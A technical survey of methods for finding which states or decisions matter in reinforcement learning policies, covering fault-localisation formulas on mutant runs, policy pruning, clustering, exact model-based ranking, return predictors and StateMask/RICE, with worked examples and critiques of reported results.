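Ochiai multiplies the share of failing tests that run the part by the share of tests running the part that fail, then takes the square root. It comes from a 1957 study of where soles live around Japan. Tarantula compares the share of failing tests that run the part with the share of passing tests that do. Zoltar heavily penalises any part that some failing tests skip and some passing tests run. Wong-II subtracts one count from another.

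In the fee program, Tarantula gives 1 to the faulty line, 0.75 to the condition above it and 0.5 to the line that every test runs. Ochiai gives them 1, 0.82 and 0.63, and the other two formulas rank the lines in the same order. All four measure correlation, so a harmless line that runs in exactly the same tests as the faulty one would get the same score.

### From lines of code to states

To apply statistical fault localisation to a policy, Pouget and colleagues treat each state as a program part and each run as a test. In an ordinary run the agent always takes the policy's action, so there would be nothing to compare. They therefore create mutant executions, runs in which a default action replaces the policy's action in some states, called mutated states. The user chooses the number of runs, a pass condition, a default action, a mutation rate and a state abstraction.

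The pass condition sorts the runs into successes and failures. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, a run passes if it earns the full 200 points, meaning the pole never fell. In MiniGrid, the agent has to get through a hole in a wall, and the positions of both change from run to run. The reward shrinks the longer the agent takes, and a run passes if the reward is at least 0.8. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that if a state comes up only after the agent has earned enough to pass, the decision made there gets no credit, even if it would have earned many more points.

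SBFL works best with about as many failures as passes, so most experiments use a pass mark chosen to achieve this. However, the final paper lists a pass mark of 0 points for Breakout, which every run would meet because the game never deducts points. SBFL can't rank anything without failures, yet the paper reports a good ranking for Breakout. The listed pass mark is probably a mistake or on a different scale, and an earlier version of the paper gave 19 points. It would be safer to choose a new pass mark when repeating the experiment.

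The default can be a single action or a whole second policy. In the main experiments, it is to repeat the previous action. For a car, the default could be to keep driving forwards, and the pass condition could be avoiding a crash. The ranking would then show which of the car's decisions did most to prevent a crash, compared with driving forwards.

The procedure chooses which states to mutate as the run proceeds, so it never wastes a mutation on a state that the agent doesn't reach. When the agent first reaches a state in a run, the procedure mutates it with probability $\mu$, the mutation rate, and keeps that choice if the agent returns to the state later in the run. Mutations can also lead the agent to states that it would normally never see, and the method can then rank those as well.

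A mutation rate that is too high makes nearly every run fail, and one that is too low changes too few actions to learn from. Pouget and colleagues settled on 0.2 by trial and error for MiniGrid and the Atari games, and used 0.4 for CartPole. A rate of 0.2 replaces about 120 actions in a 600-step Atari run that never revisits a state.

Counting only works if states recur, but two frames of a video game are almost never identical. The procedure therefore uses a state abstraction, a mapping that groups similar states and treats each group as one state. For Atari, Pouget and colleagues cropped the picture, turned it grey, shrank it to 18 by 14 pixels and rounded each pixel's brightness to a whole number from 0 to 8. For CartPole, they rounded the numbers that describe the cart and the pole and dropped their signs. This usefully merges mirror images, such as a pole leaning left and a pole leaning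 right. But if they dropped each sign separately, it also merges a pole that is falling to the right with one that leans right but is swinging back up, and these call for different actions.

After the runs, each abstract state has four counts: the failed and passed runs in which the agent took the default action there, and the failed and passed runs in which it took its own action. The counts exclude runs that never reached the state.

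### The robot in 400 mutant runs

For the robot with four decisions, suppose the mutation rate is 1/2, the default is to repeat the previous action, and the robot starts out facing straight, so that repeating at A means going straight. In about 200 of 400 runs, the procedure mutates C, so the robot goes straight there and the run fails. In the other 200, the robot goes right at C, and 180 of these runs reach the goal directly. The remaining 20 come to the blocked door at D, where the procedure mutates half of them. In those 10 runs, the robot keeps going right and fails. In total, about 210 runs fail and 190 pass.

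| State | Default action, failed | Default action, passed | Own action, failed | Own action, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 95 | 105 | 95 |
| B | 105 | 95 | 105 | 95 |
| C | 200 | 0 | 10 | 190 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

At A and B the default action is the same as the policy's own, so mutation changes nothing there and the failures split evenly. If we count mutation as the "executed" element, the formulas give these scores:

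| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Tarantula | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Zoltar | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Wong-II | 10 | 10 | 200 | 10 |

All four measures identify C, but they differ on D. Ochiai, Tarantula and Zoltar depend on proportions, and D has a perfect record: in the 20 runs that reached it, the default action always failed and the robot's own action always succeeded. C scores slightly lower on Ochiai and Zoltar because in 10 runs the robot chose correctly at C but failed later at D. Wong-II depends on the number of runs, and only 10 runs failed through a mutation at D. Choosing a formula therefore again involves deciding whether a rare state should count for less.

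Wong-II ties D with A and B only because of the mutation rate. A and B score 10 because slightly more than half of all runs fail, and they would score 0 if exactly half failed. With a mutation rate of 0.2, most runs pass, and A and B drop to about −45. With a rate of 0.8, most runs fail, and A and B rise to about 202. D scores 6 at both of these rates. The other three measures rank D above A and B at all these rates.

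Proportions don't reflect how much evidence they are based on. If half the runs fail and the mutation rate is 0.2, a state that comes up in only one run has a 10% chance of being mutated in a failed run purely by chance, and Ochiai then gives it a perfect score. With a large state space and a limited number of runs, such states can fill the top of the list.

Implementing the definitions as printed can produce the wrong ranking. In their text, Pouget and colleagues count the policy's own action as "executed" and the default action as "not executed". With those counts in the printed formulas, Ochiai gives 0.05 to C, 0 to D and 0.51 to A and B, so the two irrelevant decisions, A and B, rank highest. This happens because the formulas give high scores to actions associated with failure, and in these runs that is the default action. Counting the default action as "executed", as in the table of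 scores, fixes the ranking. Keeping the definition in the text and swapping passes with failures also puts the robot's four states in the right order.

The policy version has an advantage over SBFL in software because it chooses mutations at random. The lines that a software test runs are not chosen at random, so a line may look suspicious merely because it tends to run alongside the faulty one. In a mutant run, a random draw decides whether to mutate a state, and nothing earlier in the run affects the draw. If runs fail more often when the state is mutated than when it is not, then apart from chance, the mutation caused the difference. The simplest score would be this difference in failure rates, which is 0 for A and B, 0.95 for C and 1 for D. It is easier to interpret than Ochiai and is similar to the causal ranking by McNamee and Chockler.

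The method changes several decisions at once, so it can also detect some redundancy. In the example of the two cupboards that each hold a key, skipping one key alone does no harm. With a mutation rate of 1/2, the decision to take each key still gets an Ochiai score of 0.71, against 0.35 for an irrelevant decision.

### How much of a policy one can prune

To test their rankings, Pouget and colleagues built pruned policies, which keep the original policy's actions in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. They started with no states kept, added states in order of rank, and measured each pruned policy's reward over 100 runs in MiniGrid and CartPole and 50 in the Atari games. If the ranking is good, the reward should recover quickly. They report two figures for the point at which the reward reaches 90% of the original: the share of ranked states kept, and the share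 of steps in a run of the pruned policy on which the original policy still chooses the action.

| Task | States kept | Steps on which the policy still acts |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 22% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 76% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 93% |

For the Atari games, 0% is the reward of an agent that acts at random. Six of these games never reached 90%, no matter how many states were restored.

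The policies look much simpler in the first column than in the second. In Space Invaders, 30% of the states are enough, but the agent spends most of its time in them, so the policy still makes 93% of the decisions. The conjecture behind the method is about the decisions in a run, meaning steps, so the second column is the relevant test. CartPole supports the conjecture clearly, Pong to some extent, and Breakout only weakly. In MiniGrid and Space Invaders, the policy makes most of the decisions.

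The share of states also depends heavily on how the abstraction groups them. Pouget and colleagues tried a second abstraction for Breakout that uses only the rough positions of the ball and the paddle. To recover half of the original reward, they had to keep 40% of the states instead of 10%, but the policy acted on only 41% of the steps instead of 54%. The new ranking is therefore much worse when measured by the share of states but better when measured by the share of steps.

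However, the 93% figure for Space Invaders counts every step in a kept state, even if the policy would have repeated its previous action there anyway, so it doesn't mean that 93% of the decisions matter. An early version of the paper defined the complexity of a run as the fraction of decisions that differ from the default. That is closer to a measure of how many decisions matter, but the tables don't report it. All these figures are upper limits, because a better ranking might find a smaller selection of states that is still enough.

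In all 21 Atari games where half of the reward was recovered, SBFL needed fewer states than a random ranking to do so, often far fewer. In Pong, it needed 10% of states, compared with 50% for the random ranking. However, the pruned policies based on the random ranking used the original policy on a smaller share of steps in five of those games, and on an equal share in two more. In BattleZone, the share was 42% with the random ranking and 76% with SBFL.

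The comparison also favours SBFL because Pouget and colleagues took the best result among the four formulas at each point on the curve. They argue that a user is free to choose any of the formulas, and that using several measures is also good practice in software testing. But a user can't know which formula is best without running all the pruned policies, and the reported curve may switch between formulas, so no single ranking necessarily achieves it. Selecting the best result also favours lucky measurements. If four rankings were equally good and their measured rewards differed only by chance, the best of the four would be about one standard error too high on average. The random ranking's results were not selected in this way. This difference can't explain a gap like the one in Pong, but it could easily explain the one in Seaquest, where SBFL needed 55% of steps and the random ranking 56%.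 It would be fairer to choose the formula using one set of runs and measure its reward on another, or to compare SBFL with the best of four random rankings.

Restoring a state can make a pruned policy worse, because the agent may then enter an area where it still takes default actions and fail there. The curve therefore shows, for each number of restored states, the best reward achieved with that many or fewer. This is reasonable for someone looking for a good pruned policy, but it hides the drops in reward, which would show how much the value of one decision depends on which others are restored.

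How much a task can be pruned also seems to depend on the agent. The early version of the paper tested a different Pong agent, which scored 6.5 on average, compared with 6.7 for the later one. To reach 90% of the reward, the early agent's pruned policy had to use the original policy on 89% of steps, while the later agent's needed it on 42%. Part of this difference may come from chance or changes in the procedure, since the MiniGrid figure also changed between versions, from 85% to 76%. Still, it would be wrong to conclude that Pong agents in general need the original policy on only 42% of steps.

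The results also depend on the default action. Pouget and colleagues repeated their experiments with random actions in place of repeated ones. To keep 90% of the reward, the CartPole policy had to act on 61% of steps instead of 22%, the Pong policy on 96% instead of 42%, and the Breakout policy on 95% instead of 54%. Berzerk, Qbert and Riverraid had reached 90% with repeated actions but did not with random ones. In Phoenix, however, the random default worked better, and the policy had to act on 71% of steps instead of 97%. Repeating the last action is usually sensible in a game that changes little from frame to frame, and this accounts for much of the apparent simplicity in CartPole, Pong and Breakout.

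The games that never recovered illustrate a more practical problem. In the experiments, a pruned policy takes the default action in any state that didn't come up during the ranking, even when it has supposedly restored 100% of the states. In Boxing, 75% of the states the agent visited were new, and the pruned policy recovered only 30% of the reward. The large share of new states isn't surprising, since pictures of 252 pixels with nine brightness levels can take about $10^{240}$ forms, and the ranking used 500 or 1,000 runs (the paper gives both numbers). Pouget and colleagues suggest more runs, a better abstraction, or letting the original policy act in states without a rank. The last would be the safest for a pruned policy in actual use, though it would also make a poor ranking look better than it is.

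Even so, the rankings reflect more than how often the agent visits each state. In CartPole the pole is upright most of the time, but Ochiai gives the highest scores to states in which it is close to falling. Ranking states by visit count restores the reward with few states, but it does so by letting the policy choose the action at most steps. Ranking with fault localisation is also quick, taking 20 to 35 minutes per Atari game and under ten minutes for CartPole, and it requires neither action values nor access to the network.

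### Ranking groups of states

In *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2024) object that a single state can hardly matter much by itself in a complex task. An agent may need a sequence of actions, or several decisions far apart in time, to earn a reward. They therefore look for groups of states that matter together and rank the groups.

SBFL detects redundancy between two keys, but does so less reliably in larger groups. If five cupboards each held a key and one key was enough, the robot would fail only if it skipped all five. At a mutation rate of 0.2, this would happen in about one run in 3,000, so a test with 1,000 runs would probably contain no such failure. At a rate of 0.8, it would happen in about a third of runs. But if the robot needed all five keys, it would almost never succeed at that rate.

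Levin and Chockler use both kinds of run. In one collection, the mutation rate is above 1/2, and they record which states kept the policy's own action in the runs that succeeded. This collection contains small groups of states where keeping the policy's action is enough for success. In the other, the rate is below 1/2, and they record which states took the default action in the runs that failed. This one contains small groups of states where switching to the default action causes failure.

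They then borrow a technique from text search, which treats a word as informative about a document if it is frequent there and rare elsewhere. Here a recorded set $D$ takes the place of the document and a state $t$ that of the word. Each state in the set gets the weight

$$TF(D,t) = R(D)^2 - T$$

where $R(D)$ is the reward of the runs with that set, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $T$ is 0 for the first collection and 1 for the second. A state gets a weight near +1 if it belongs to a small set that earned a high reward, and near −1 if it belongs to a set whose mutation ruined the run. States outside the set get 0. A second factor reduces the weight of states that turn up in many sets.

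Levin and Chockler then apply principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Each direction is a weighted combination of states, and the states with the largest weights, positive or negative, form a cluster. For each cluster, they run the policy with only that cluster kept, then rank the clusters by the reward the policy earns. They do this for each collection separately and for the two combined, which gives three rankings.

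Principal component analysis ignores anything that doesn't vary. If the robot can only succeed with its own action at C, then C belongs to every successful set in the first collection. If success is also all or nothing, C has the same weight in each of those sets, so the analysis of that collection gives no importance to the most important decision. The second collection and the combined one don't have this problem, since C is missing from some of their sets. Taking the largest weights regardless of sign also puts decisions that can replace each other in the same cluster as decisions that are needed together, so a reader who sees two states in one cluster can't tell whether the agent needs both or just one of them.

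Levin and Chockler report that in many Atari games, clustering beats either SBFL or the ranking by visits, but not both. They show Bowling and Krull in detail because these games suited the method best. In Bowling, all three cluster rankings needed far fewer states than SBFL to recover most of the reward, but more than the ranking by visits. Measured by steps, the best cluster ranking did about as well as the ranking by visits, needing fewer steps to reach 80% of the reward but more to reach 95%. In Krull, one cluster ranking did better than every other method when measured by steps. Levin and Chockler infer that Krull contains states that are neither especially common nor important individually, but that together restore much of the reward.

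That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. SBFL never tests its ranking before using it, whereas the cluster method runs the policy with each candidate cluster and orders the clusters by the resulting reward. Some of the gain may come from this extra testing. To separate the two effects, one could form random groups of the same size, rank them by reward too, and see how much worse they do than the clusters. Levin and Chockler recommend trying several methods for each task, and note that a user study would be needed to show whether simplified policies help people understand an agent.

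### Computing the ranking instead of sampling it

With a complete model of the environment, one can do without random mutations altogether. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, assume such a model and look for the states in which a policy might behave unsafely. For each action in a state, they compute the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could still achieve afterwards. A state's importance is the difference between its best and its worst action:

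$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_{a,a'} \big( e_{opt}(s,a) - e_{opt}(s,a') \big)$$

This is the value gap again, with the probability of safety in place of the return. The method then queries the policy for its actions in the top-ranked states, removes all other actions in those states from the model, and recomputes everything. It also keeps a pessimistic estimate alongside the optimistic one, assuming the worst possible action in every state it has not yet queried. Once the pessimistic estimate for a state is high enough, it proves that the policy is safe from that state onward, as long as the model is correct.

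Suppose "safe" means that the robot's run never ends before it reaches the goal. B, C and D each have an importance of 1, and A has 0. After the method asks about B, C and D, the pessimistic estimate is 1 in every state. It has verified the whole policy without asking about A, because the robot ends up at B whatever it does there. For the faulty copy that goes straight at D, the same three questions give an estimate of 0 at D and 0.9 at the other three states.

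B again scores highly because of one absurd action, going left. That is appropriate here, since a tester wants to check that the policy avoids it.

In a grid world with lava and slippery tiles, Pranger and colleagues classified all 196 states as safe or unsafe after querying 33 of the policy's decisions. When they chose states at random instead, they had to query nearly all of them. For a drone task with 25,517 states, the ranking cut the running time from about 30 minutes to under five. In a skiing game with around 2.2 million states, they also grouped similar important states and tested only a fifth of each group. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five and the average running time from 127 minutes to 86, but the guarantee no longer holds because an untested state in a group may be unsafe.

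*COOL-MC* (2026) also computes exact probabilities, for policies that decide how many blood platelets to order. It replaces one action with another wherever the policy chooses the first, then recalculates, for example, the probability of running out within 200 steps. This measures exactly how much a type of decision matters, but doesn't show which states it matters most in.

Pouget and colleagues concede that a pruned policy is no simpler to write down. It still contains the full neural network, plus a list of states in which to ignore it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) addresses this by starting from decision-tree policies, so that removing a part makes the policy itself shorter. After each change, the method runs the policy again and keeps the change only if a statistical test indicates that the result is not meaningfully worse,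 which is a stricter rule than picking the best point on a curve.

### Counting failures without changing any actions

Several recent methods apply the SBFL formulas to ordinary runs, without mutations. Kanwal and colleagues use them on robot arms that follow natural-language instructions such as "pick up the apple". They divide the space around the arm into small cubes and treat each cube as a program part, which a run "executes" if the gripper passes through it. A new run gets the score of the most suspicious cube it visits.

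They compared 34 formulas on 96,000 simulated runs, measuring the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best two formulas, Harmonic Mean and Rogot2, reached 0.70. Tarantula reached 0.65, Zoltar 0.64 and Ochiai 0.47, which is no better than guessing. Ochiai probably does badly because it gives high scores to cubes that every run passes through, such as those near the start. About 63% of the runs failed, so such a cube scores $\sqrt{0.63} \approx 0.79$. A cube that a tenth of the failing runs visit, and no successful runs, scores only $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$. Every run then gets its score from the same uninformative cubes. The method by Pouget and colleagues compares mutated with unmutated visits to a state, so a visit alone doesn't make the state suspicious.

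The best formula also changed with the size of the cubes. With the largest cubes, Tarantula came first for three of the four robot models and second for the other. With the smallest, it ranked between 10th and 16th, while Zoltar moved from 14th place or lower into the top five. Similarly, the best formula for a policy could well depend on how coarsely the abstraction groups states, so a formula that works for one abstraction may not work for another. This supports trying several formulas.

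Kanwal and colleagues say that their scores predict failure but don't locate its cause, because nobody knows which cube, if any, is faulty. Without random mutations, a cube may be suspicious only because the gripper goes there after something has already gone wrong.

Researchers have also applied SBFL to language-model agents. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) ranks combinations of agent, action and state in a multi-agent team and identifies the highest-scoring one as the cause of the failure. *SkillSmith* (2026) uses Ochiai to rank an agent's skills and tools, but checks the top-ranked ones with counterfactual tests before proposing a repair. It seems sensible to make a shortlist using correlation, which takes little computation, and then confirm it by intervention.

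*Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that language-model agents often repair their own mistakes, so a successful run may contain an action that causes failures elsewhere. Counting that run in the action's favour would make the action look less suspect. The method therefore has a language model read the steps around each action and judge whether the action introduced an error, even if the agent later recovered. For mutant runs of a game-playing policy, it is often right to count only whether the run succeeded, because if the agent can usually recover from a default action, its own action in that state matters less to the result. But a developer who wants to find mistakes, including those that didn't make the run fail, needs to have each action judged for errors.

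## Learning which steps decide the outcome

Fault localisation scores a state by counting runs, so it can't score a state that never appeared in those runs. A neural network can score unfamiliar states because it tends to give similar inputs similar scores. Some researchers train a network to predict the return of a recorded run and call a step important if the prediction relies on it. Others train a network to find the steps at which an agent can act at random without losing return, and call the remaining steps important.

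### Predicting the return from recorded runs

EDGE, the method by Guo and colleagues, needs only the states, actions and rewards from many runs of one agent. A simpler approach would be to train a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of it, to predict the final reward. One could then use a saliency method to see which steps the network relied on. Guo and colleagues object that such methods usually approximate the network, which adds errors. Some networks instead put a visible weight on each input, but later layers can use the inputs in ways that the weights don't reflect. EDGE therefore places its weights in the last layer. It works as follows:

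1. A recurrent network reads the state-action pairs of run $i$ in order and produces a vector $h_{i,t}$ for each step $t$. A small second network turns the last of these vectors into a summary of the whole run, $e_i$.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs get similar outputs, assigns a number $f_{i,t}$ to each step.
3. A linear formula predicts the final reward $y_i$ from these numbers.
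4. The weights in that formula are the importance scores.

The Gaussian process measures similarity with functions called kernels. EDGE adds up two of them, one that compares individual steps and one that compares the runs they belong to:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_{i,t}, f_{j,u}) = \alpha_{\text{step}}^2\, k_{\text{step}}(h_{i,t}, h_{j,u}) + \alpha_{\text{run}}^2\, k_{\text{run}}(e_i, e_j)$$

Each kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The prediction is then

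$$y_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, f_{i,t} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. If the result is a category, such as a win or a loss, each category has its own set of weights. An exact calculation would have to invert a matrix with one row for every step of every run, or 200,000 rows for 1,000 runs of 200 steps. Guo and colleagues avoid this by comparing the steps with a much smaller set of learned reference points.

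The weight $w_t$ is the same in every run, so a high weight at step 30 means that step 30 tends to matter, even if the agent is attacking then in one run and defending in another. To explain a single run, Guo and colleagues look for steps that are strongly correlated with the high-weight steps. They also describe a version in which a small network computes separate weights for each run.

Even within one run, the weights are hard to interpret. The vector for a late step carries information about all the earlier ones, so a high weight near the end may reflect something that happened at the start. The run-level kernel causes another problem. It compares a run with itself at every pair of steps in that run, and the result is always 1, so it adds the same amount $v_i$ to every step. If $u_{i,t}$ is the step-level part, the prediction becomes

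$$y_i = \alpha_{\text{step}} \sum_t w_t\, u_{i,t} + \alpha_{\text{run}}\, v_i \sum_t w_t + \varepsilon$$

If $v_i$ alone is enough to predict the result, only the sum of the weights matters, and the individual weights could be almost anything. This could well happen, since the summary $e_i$ comes from a network that has processed the whole run.

Yu and colleagues wanted scores for individual runs of security agents, such as one that alters malware step by step until a detector misses it. Their method, AIRS, also begins with a recurrent network, which turns the states of a run into vectors $x_0, \ldots, x_T$. Two further networks, $\theta$ and $g$, then process each vector, and the predicted reward is

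$$r = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \theta(x_t)\, g(x_t) + b$$

The importance of step $t$ is $\theta(x_t)$, which depends on the run because $x_t$ does. But the prediction depends only on the product of $\theta$ and $g$, so doubling $\theta$ and halving $g$ at some states would change the importance scores without changing any prediction. Yu and colleagues recognise the related problem that similar runs may receive different explanations. The product seems a safer score because it is what the step adds to the predicted reward.

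AIRS has nevertheless been useful for debugging. Yu and colleagues applied it to self-driving, malware, cryptocurrency mining and attacks that spread through a computer network. For the network attacks, they used Microsoft's simulator CyberBattleSim and found two bugs in its reward function, which Microsoft's security team acknowledged. A developer looking for such bugs needs to know which steps are associated with an unexpected reward, and a predictor can show this even if it cannot identify causes.

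### Working from video alone

Recordings don't always include the agent's actions. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, therefore use only video frames and returns. Their Deep State Identifier has a return predictor, $G$, and a detector, $D$, which gives each frame a score between 0 and 1. Multiplying each frame by its score fades out the low-scoring frames. For a run with frames $s$ and return $y$, the detector learns by minimising

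$$\lambda_1\, L\big(G(s \circ D(s)),\, y\big) + \lambda_2\, \lVert D(s) \rVert_1 - \lambda_3\, L\big(G(s \circ (1 - D(s))),\, y\big)$$

where $L$ is the prediction error and $\circ$ multiplies frames by scores. The first term requires the high-scoring frames to be enough to predict the return. The second keeps the scores low, since otherwise the detector could mark every frame as critical. The third requires the prediction to fail when only the low-scoring frames remain, so that the detector doesn't leave out useful frames to keep the scores low.

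Liu and colleagues tested the detector in a grid world where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. They labelled the critical frames by hand and compared the detector's output with these labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of critical frames the detector found with the share of frames it marked that were critical. With all three terms, the F1 score was 80%. With only the first term, it was 69%, and the detector gave high scores to every frame. Leaving out only the third term made training unstable.

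In the same grid world, the detector's scores for frames around the opening of an ordinary door averaged 67% if the agent did not yet have the key and 81% if it did. A successful agent has to open ordinary doors before it can get the key, but agents that go on to fail open them too. Those earlier doors probably score lower because opening them predicts the outcome less well. Liu and colleagues instead take the difference as a sign that the detector understands how the key and the doors are related.

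### A step can foretell a win without producing it

The faulty copy of the robot with four decisions goes straight at the blocked door and so fails in one run out of ten. Suppose that when the door is not blocked, the robot goes from C into a corridor, E, where every action leads to the goal. Then all successful runs pass through E and no failed run does. A network can predict every result correctly from whether the robot reached E, and a method that uses this network to measure importance may assign all of it to E, even though no action there could change the result.

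By contrast, every run would fail without the decision at C, but the robot makes the same choice there each time, so the choice cannot help to distinguish successes from failures. The original robot always succeeds, so the network could predict a return of 1 for it without using any information from the run.

The Pong examples from Guo and colleagues show something similar. In a lost rally, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues explain that the agent lost because it was out of position. If so, it presumably made the mistake earlier, and by the highlighted steps it may have been too late to reach the ball.

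Recorded runs can reveal causes if the agent sometimes acts differently in the same state for reasons unrelated to anything else that affects the result. If the robot randomly chose a wrong action at C in 5% of runs, a predictor given the states and actions could learn how much that choice affects the result. A deterministic agent always takes the same action in a given state, so its runs provide no such comparison.

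Results from the Deep State Identifier suggest that variety in the data matters. Liu and colleagues disturbed a Pong agent's actions in the 30 states the detector scored highest and measured the drop in its win rate, in percentage points. They also ran this test on agents that had supplied none of the training runs, and compared it with disturbing 30 randomly chosen states.

| Agent under attack | Random states | Detector trained on one agent | Detector trained on several agents |
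|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that supplied training runs | 55 | 78 | 86 |
| New agent, different random seed | 63 | 31 | 85 |
| New agent, different training length | 50 | 31 | 84 |
| New agent, different network design | 50 | 40 | 77 |

A detector trained on one agent's runs did much worse than chance on new agents, but training on several agents fixed this. Liu and colleagues suggest that it helped because varied runs cover more of the possible states. Different agents also choose different actions in similar situations, which gives the predictor some of the comparisons that a single agent's runs lack.

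The detector can also highlight steps that have nothing to do with success. Liu and colleagues trained it to tell apart two policies that both reached the ball, though one entered a wrong room first. It scored the frames in that room highest. This is useful for comparing policies, but it again shows that the method highlights whatever helps with the prediction.

### Learning where an agent can act at random

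*StateMask* tests decisions by changing them. It trains a mask network that chooses 0 or 1 at every step. If it chooses 0, the agent takes its own action, and if it chooses 1, the agent takes a random different one:

$$\text{action taken} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } m_t = 0 \\ a_{\text{random}} & \text{if } m_t = 1 \end{cases}$$

The agent's policy stays fixed throughout. From the mask network's point of view, the agent is part of the environment, so one can train the network by reinforcement learning with just two actions, "leave alone" and "randomise". Its goal is to randomise many steps without changing the agent's average return. If $\eta(\pi)$ is the expected return of the original agent and $\eta(\pi_m)$ that of the masked one, the problem is

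$$\min\, |\eta(\pi_m) - \eta(\pi)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[m_t] \ge c$$

Without the condition on the right, the network could solve the problem perfectly by never randomising anything. The constant $c$ sets the minimum share of steps it has to randomise. After training, a high probability of randomising a step means the step has low importance.

In Pong, the network randomises the agent's actions while the ball moves towards the opponent and leaves them unchanged as it returns. The method differs most clearly from a return predictor near the end of a run. In one winning game of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies, *StateMask* rated the first few steps as critical because the agent was setting up its economy and army. It rated the last steps as unimportant, although they are probably the best predictor of a win. The enemy army was already gone, and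 the agent's units would have attacked the remaining buildings by themselves.

The absolute value in the objective makes training difficult. One could raise the masked agent's return whenever it is below the target and lower it whenever it is above, but it might then swing back and forth without settling. *StateMask* instead looks for updates that cannot increase the gap. Suppose the original agent earns 10 and the masked agent currently earns 8. Any new return between 8 and 12 is at most 2 away from the target, so the gap has not grown. In general, the new return should satisfy

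$$\eta(\pi_m^{\text{old}}) \le \eta(\pi_m^{\text{new}}) \le 2\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi_m^{\text{old}})$$

The new return is unknown until someone runs the new mask, so *StateMask* uses a surrogate, which estimates the return from runs with the old mask. The estimate's error has a known bound as long as the new mask behaves much like the old one. Training raises the estimate without letting it exceed the upper limit, and keeps each change to the mask small.

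The guarantee applies to an idealised version of this procedure. The actual training uses approximations that need less computation, although the gap shrank steadily in all ten games tested. The condition also cannot be met if the masked agent earns more than the original, because the upper limit is then below the lower one. This can happen with a weak agent that would sometimes do better by acting at random.

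### How well the masked agents kept their returns

*StateMask* checked the masks by comparing each agent's average discounted return over 500 runs with and without its mask. The mean relative error over the ten games was 5.17%, and the largest was 14.98%. The last column of the table gives the weight that training put on randomising more steps.

| Game | Original return | Relative error | Weight on randomising |
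|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 99.34 | 0.00% | 0 |
| StarCraft II | 0.11 | 0.40% | 0 |
| Pong | 0.20 | 0.89% | 0.0001 |
| Connect 4 | 0.91 | 2.09% | 0.001 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −0.13 | 2.58% | 0 |
| Pendulum | −144.16 | 5.56% | 0 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.76 | 6.43% | 0.00001 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 0.13 | 7.78% | 0 |
| Breakthrough | 0.98 | 11.02% | 0.001 |
| DouDizhu | 0.40 | 14.98% | 0.001 |

The percentages are not directly comparable because they depend on the size of the original return. In Kick-And-Defend, a simulated penalty shootout, 7.78% is a change of only 0.01, while in Breakthrough, a board game, 11.02% is about 0.11. Discounting can also hide late failures. A CartPole run can last 500 steps, but with the discount factor of 0.99 used here, dropping the pole at step 400 would reduce the return by only about 1%.

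A small error is a good result only if the network also randomises many steps. In five games, including CartPole, the weight on randomising was zero. A mask that randomised no steps would have met the training objective perfectly in these games, so CartPole's error of 0.00% doesn't show that the network randomised any. The scores can still be informative, since in CartPole they were highest when the pole was leaning far over. *StateMask* also tried different weights in Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass and found that they made little difference to how well the scores identified important steps.

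An unchanged average can also hide important decisions. *StateMask* acknowledges that good and bad steps in the same run may cancel out. If the mask always randomises D, the faulty robot goes left half the time and its success rate rises from 90% to 95%. The mask can then also randomise B on about 11% of visits. Half of those random actions end the run, which brings the success rate back to 90%. The mask now randomises more steps than if it had left B and D alone, with the same return. But D, where the robot makes its only mistake, appears completely unimportant.

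The mask can also miss redundant decisions, even though it changes many steps in one run. For example, the robot that collects two keys needs only one to open the door. The mask can safely randomise the first decision if it leaves the second alone whenever the robot has no key, and it can randomise the second whenever the robot already has one. In an ordinary run, the robot takes the first key and reaches the second cupboard with it, so the trained mask rates both decisions as unimportant. Changing one decision at a time gives the same result.

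### A simpler way to train the mask

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, a follow-up by much of the same team, simplify the training by assuming that acting at random is never better on average than following the policy, whatever the state. Randomising steps can then only lower the return or leave it unchanged. The proof uses the advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice. If $p(s)$ is the probability that the mask randomises state $s$, the change in return is

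$$\eta(\pi_m) - \eta(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\, p(s)\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{random}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big] \Big] \le 0$$

where the outer average is over the states that the masked agent visits. Steps at which the agent follows its own policy drop out, because their average advantage is zero. Each remaining term is zero or negative by assumption.

Since the masked agent can't beat the original, minimising the gap is the same as maximising the masked agent's return. The absolute value and the surrogate are no longer needed, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the mask. To stop it from never randomising, *RICE* adds a bonus $\alpha$ for each randomised step:

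$$R'(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, m_t$$

This reduced training time by 16.8% on average, and the resulting scores identified important steps about as well as those from *StateMask*.

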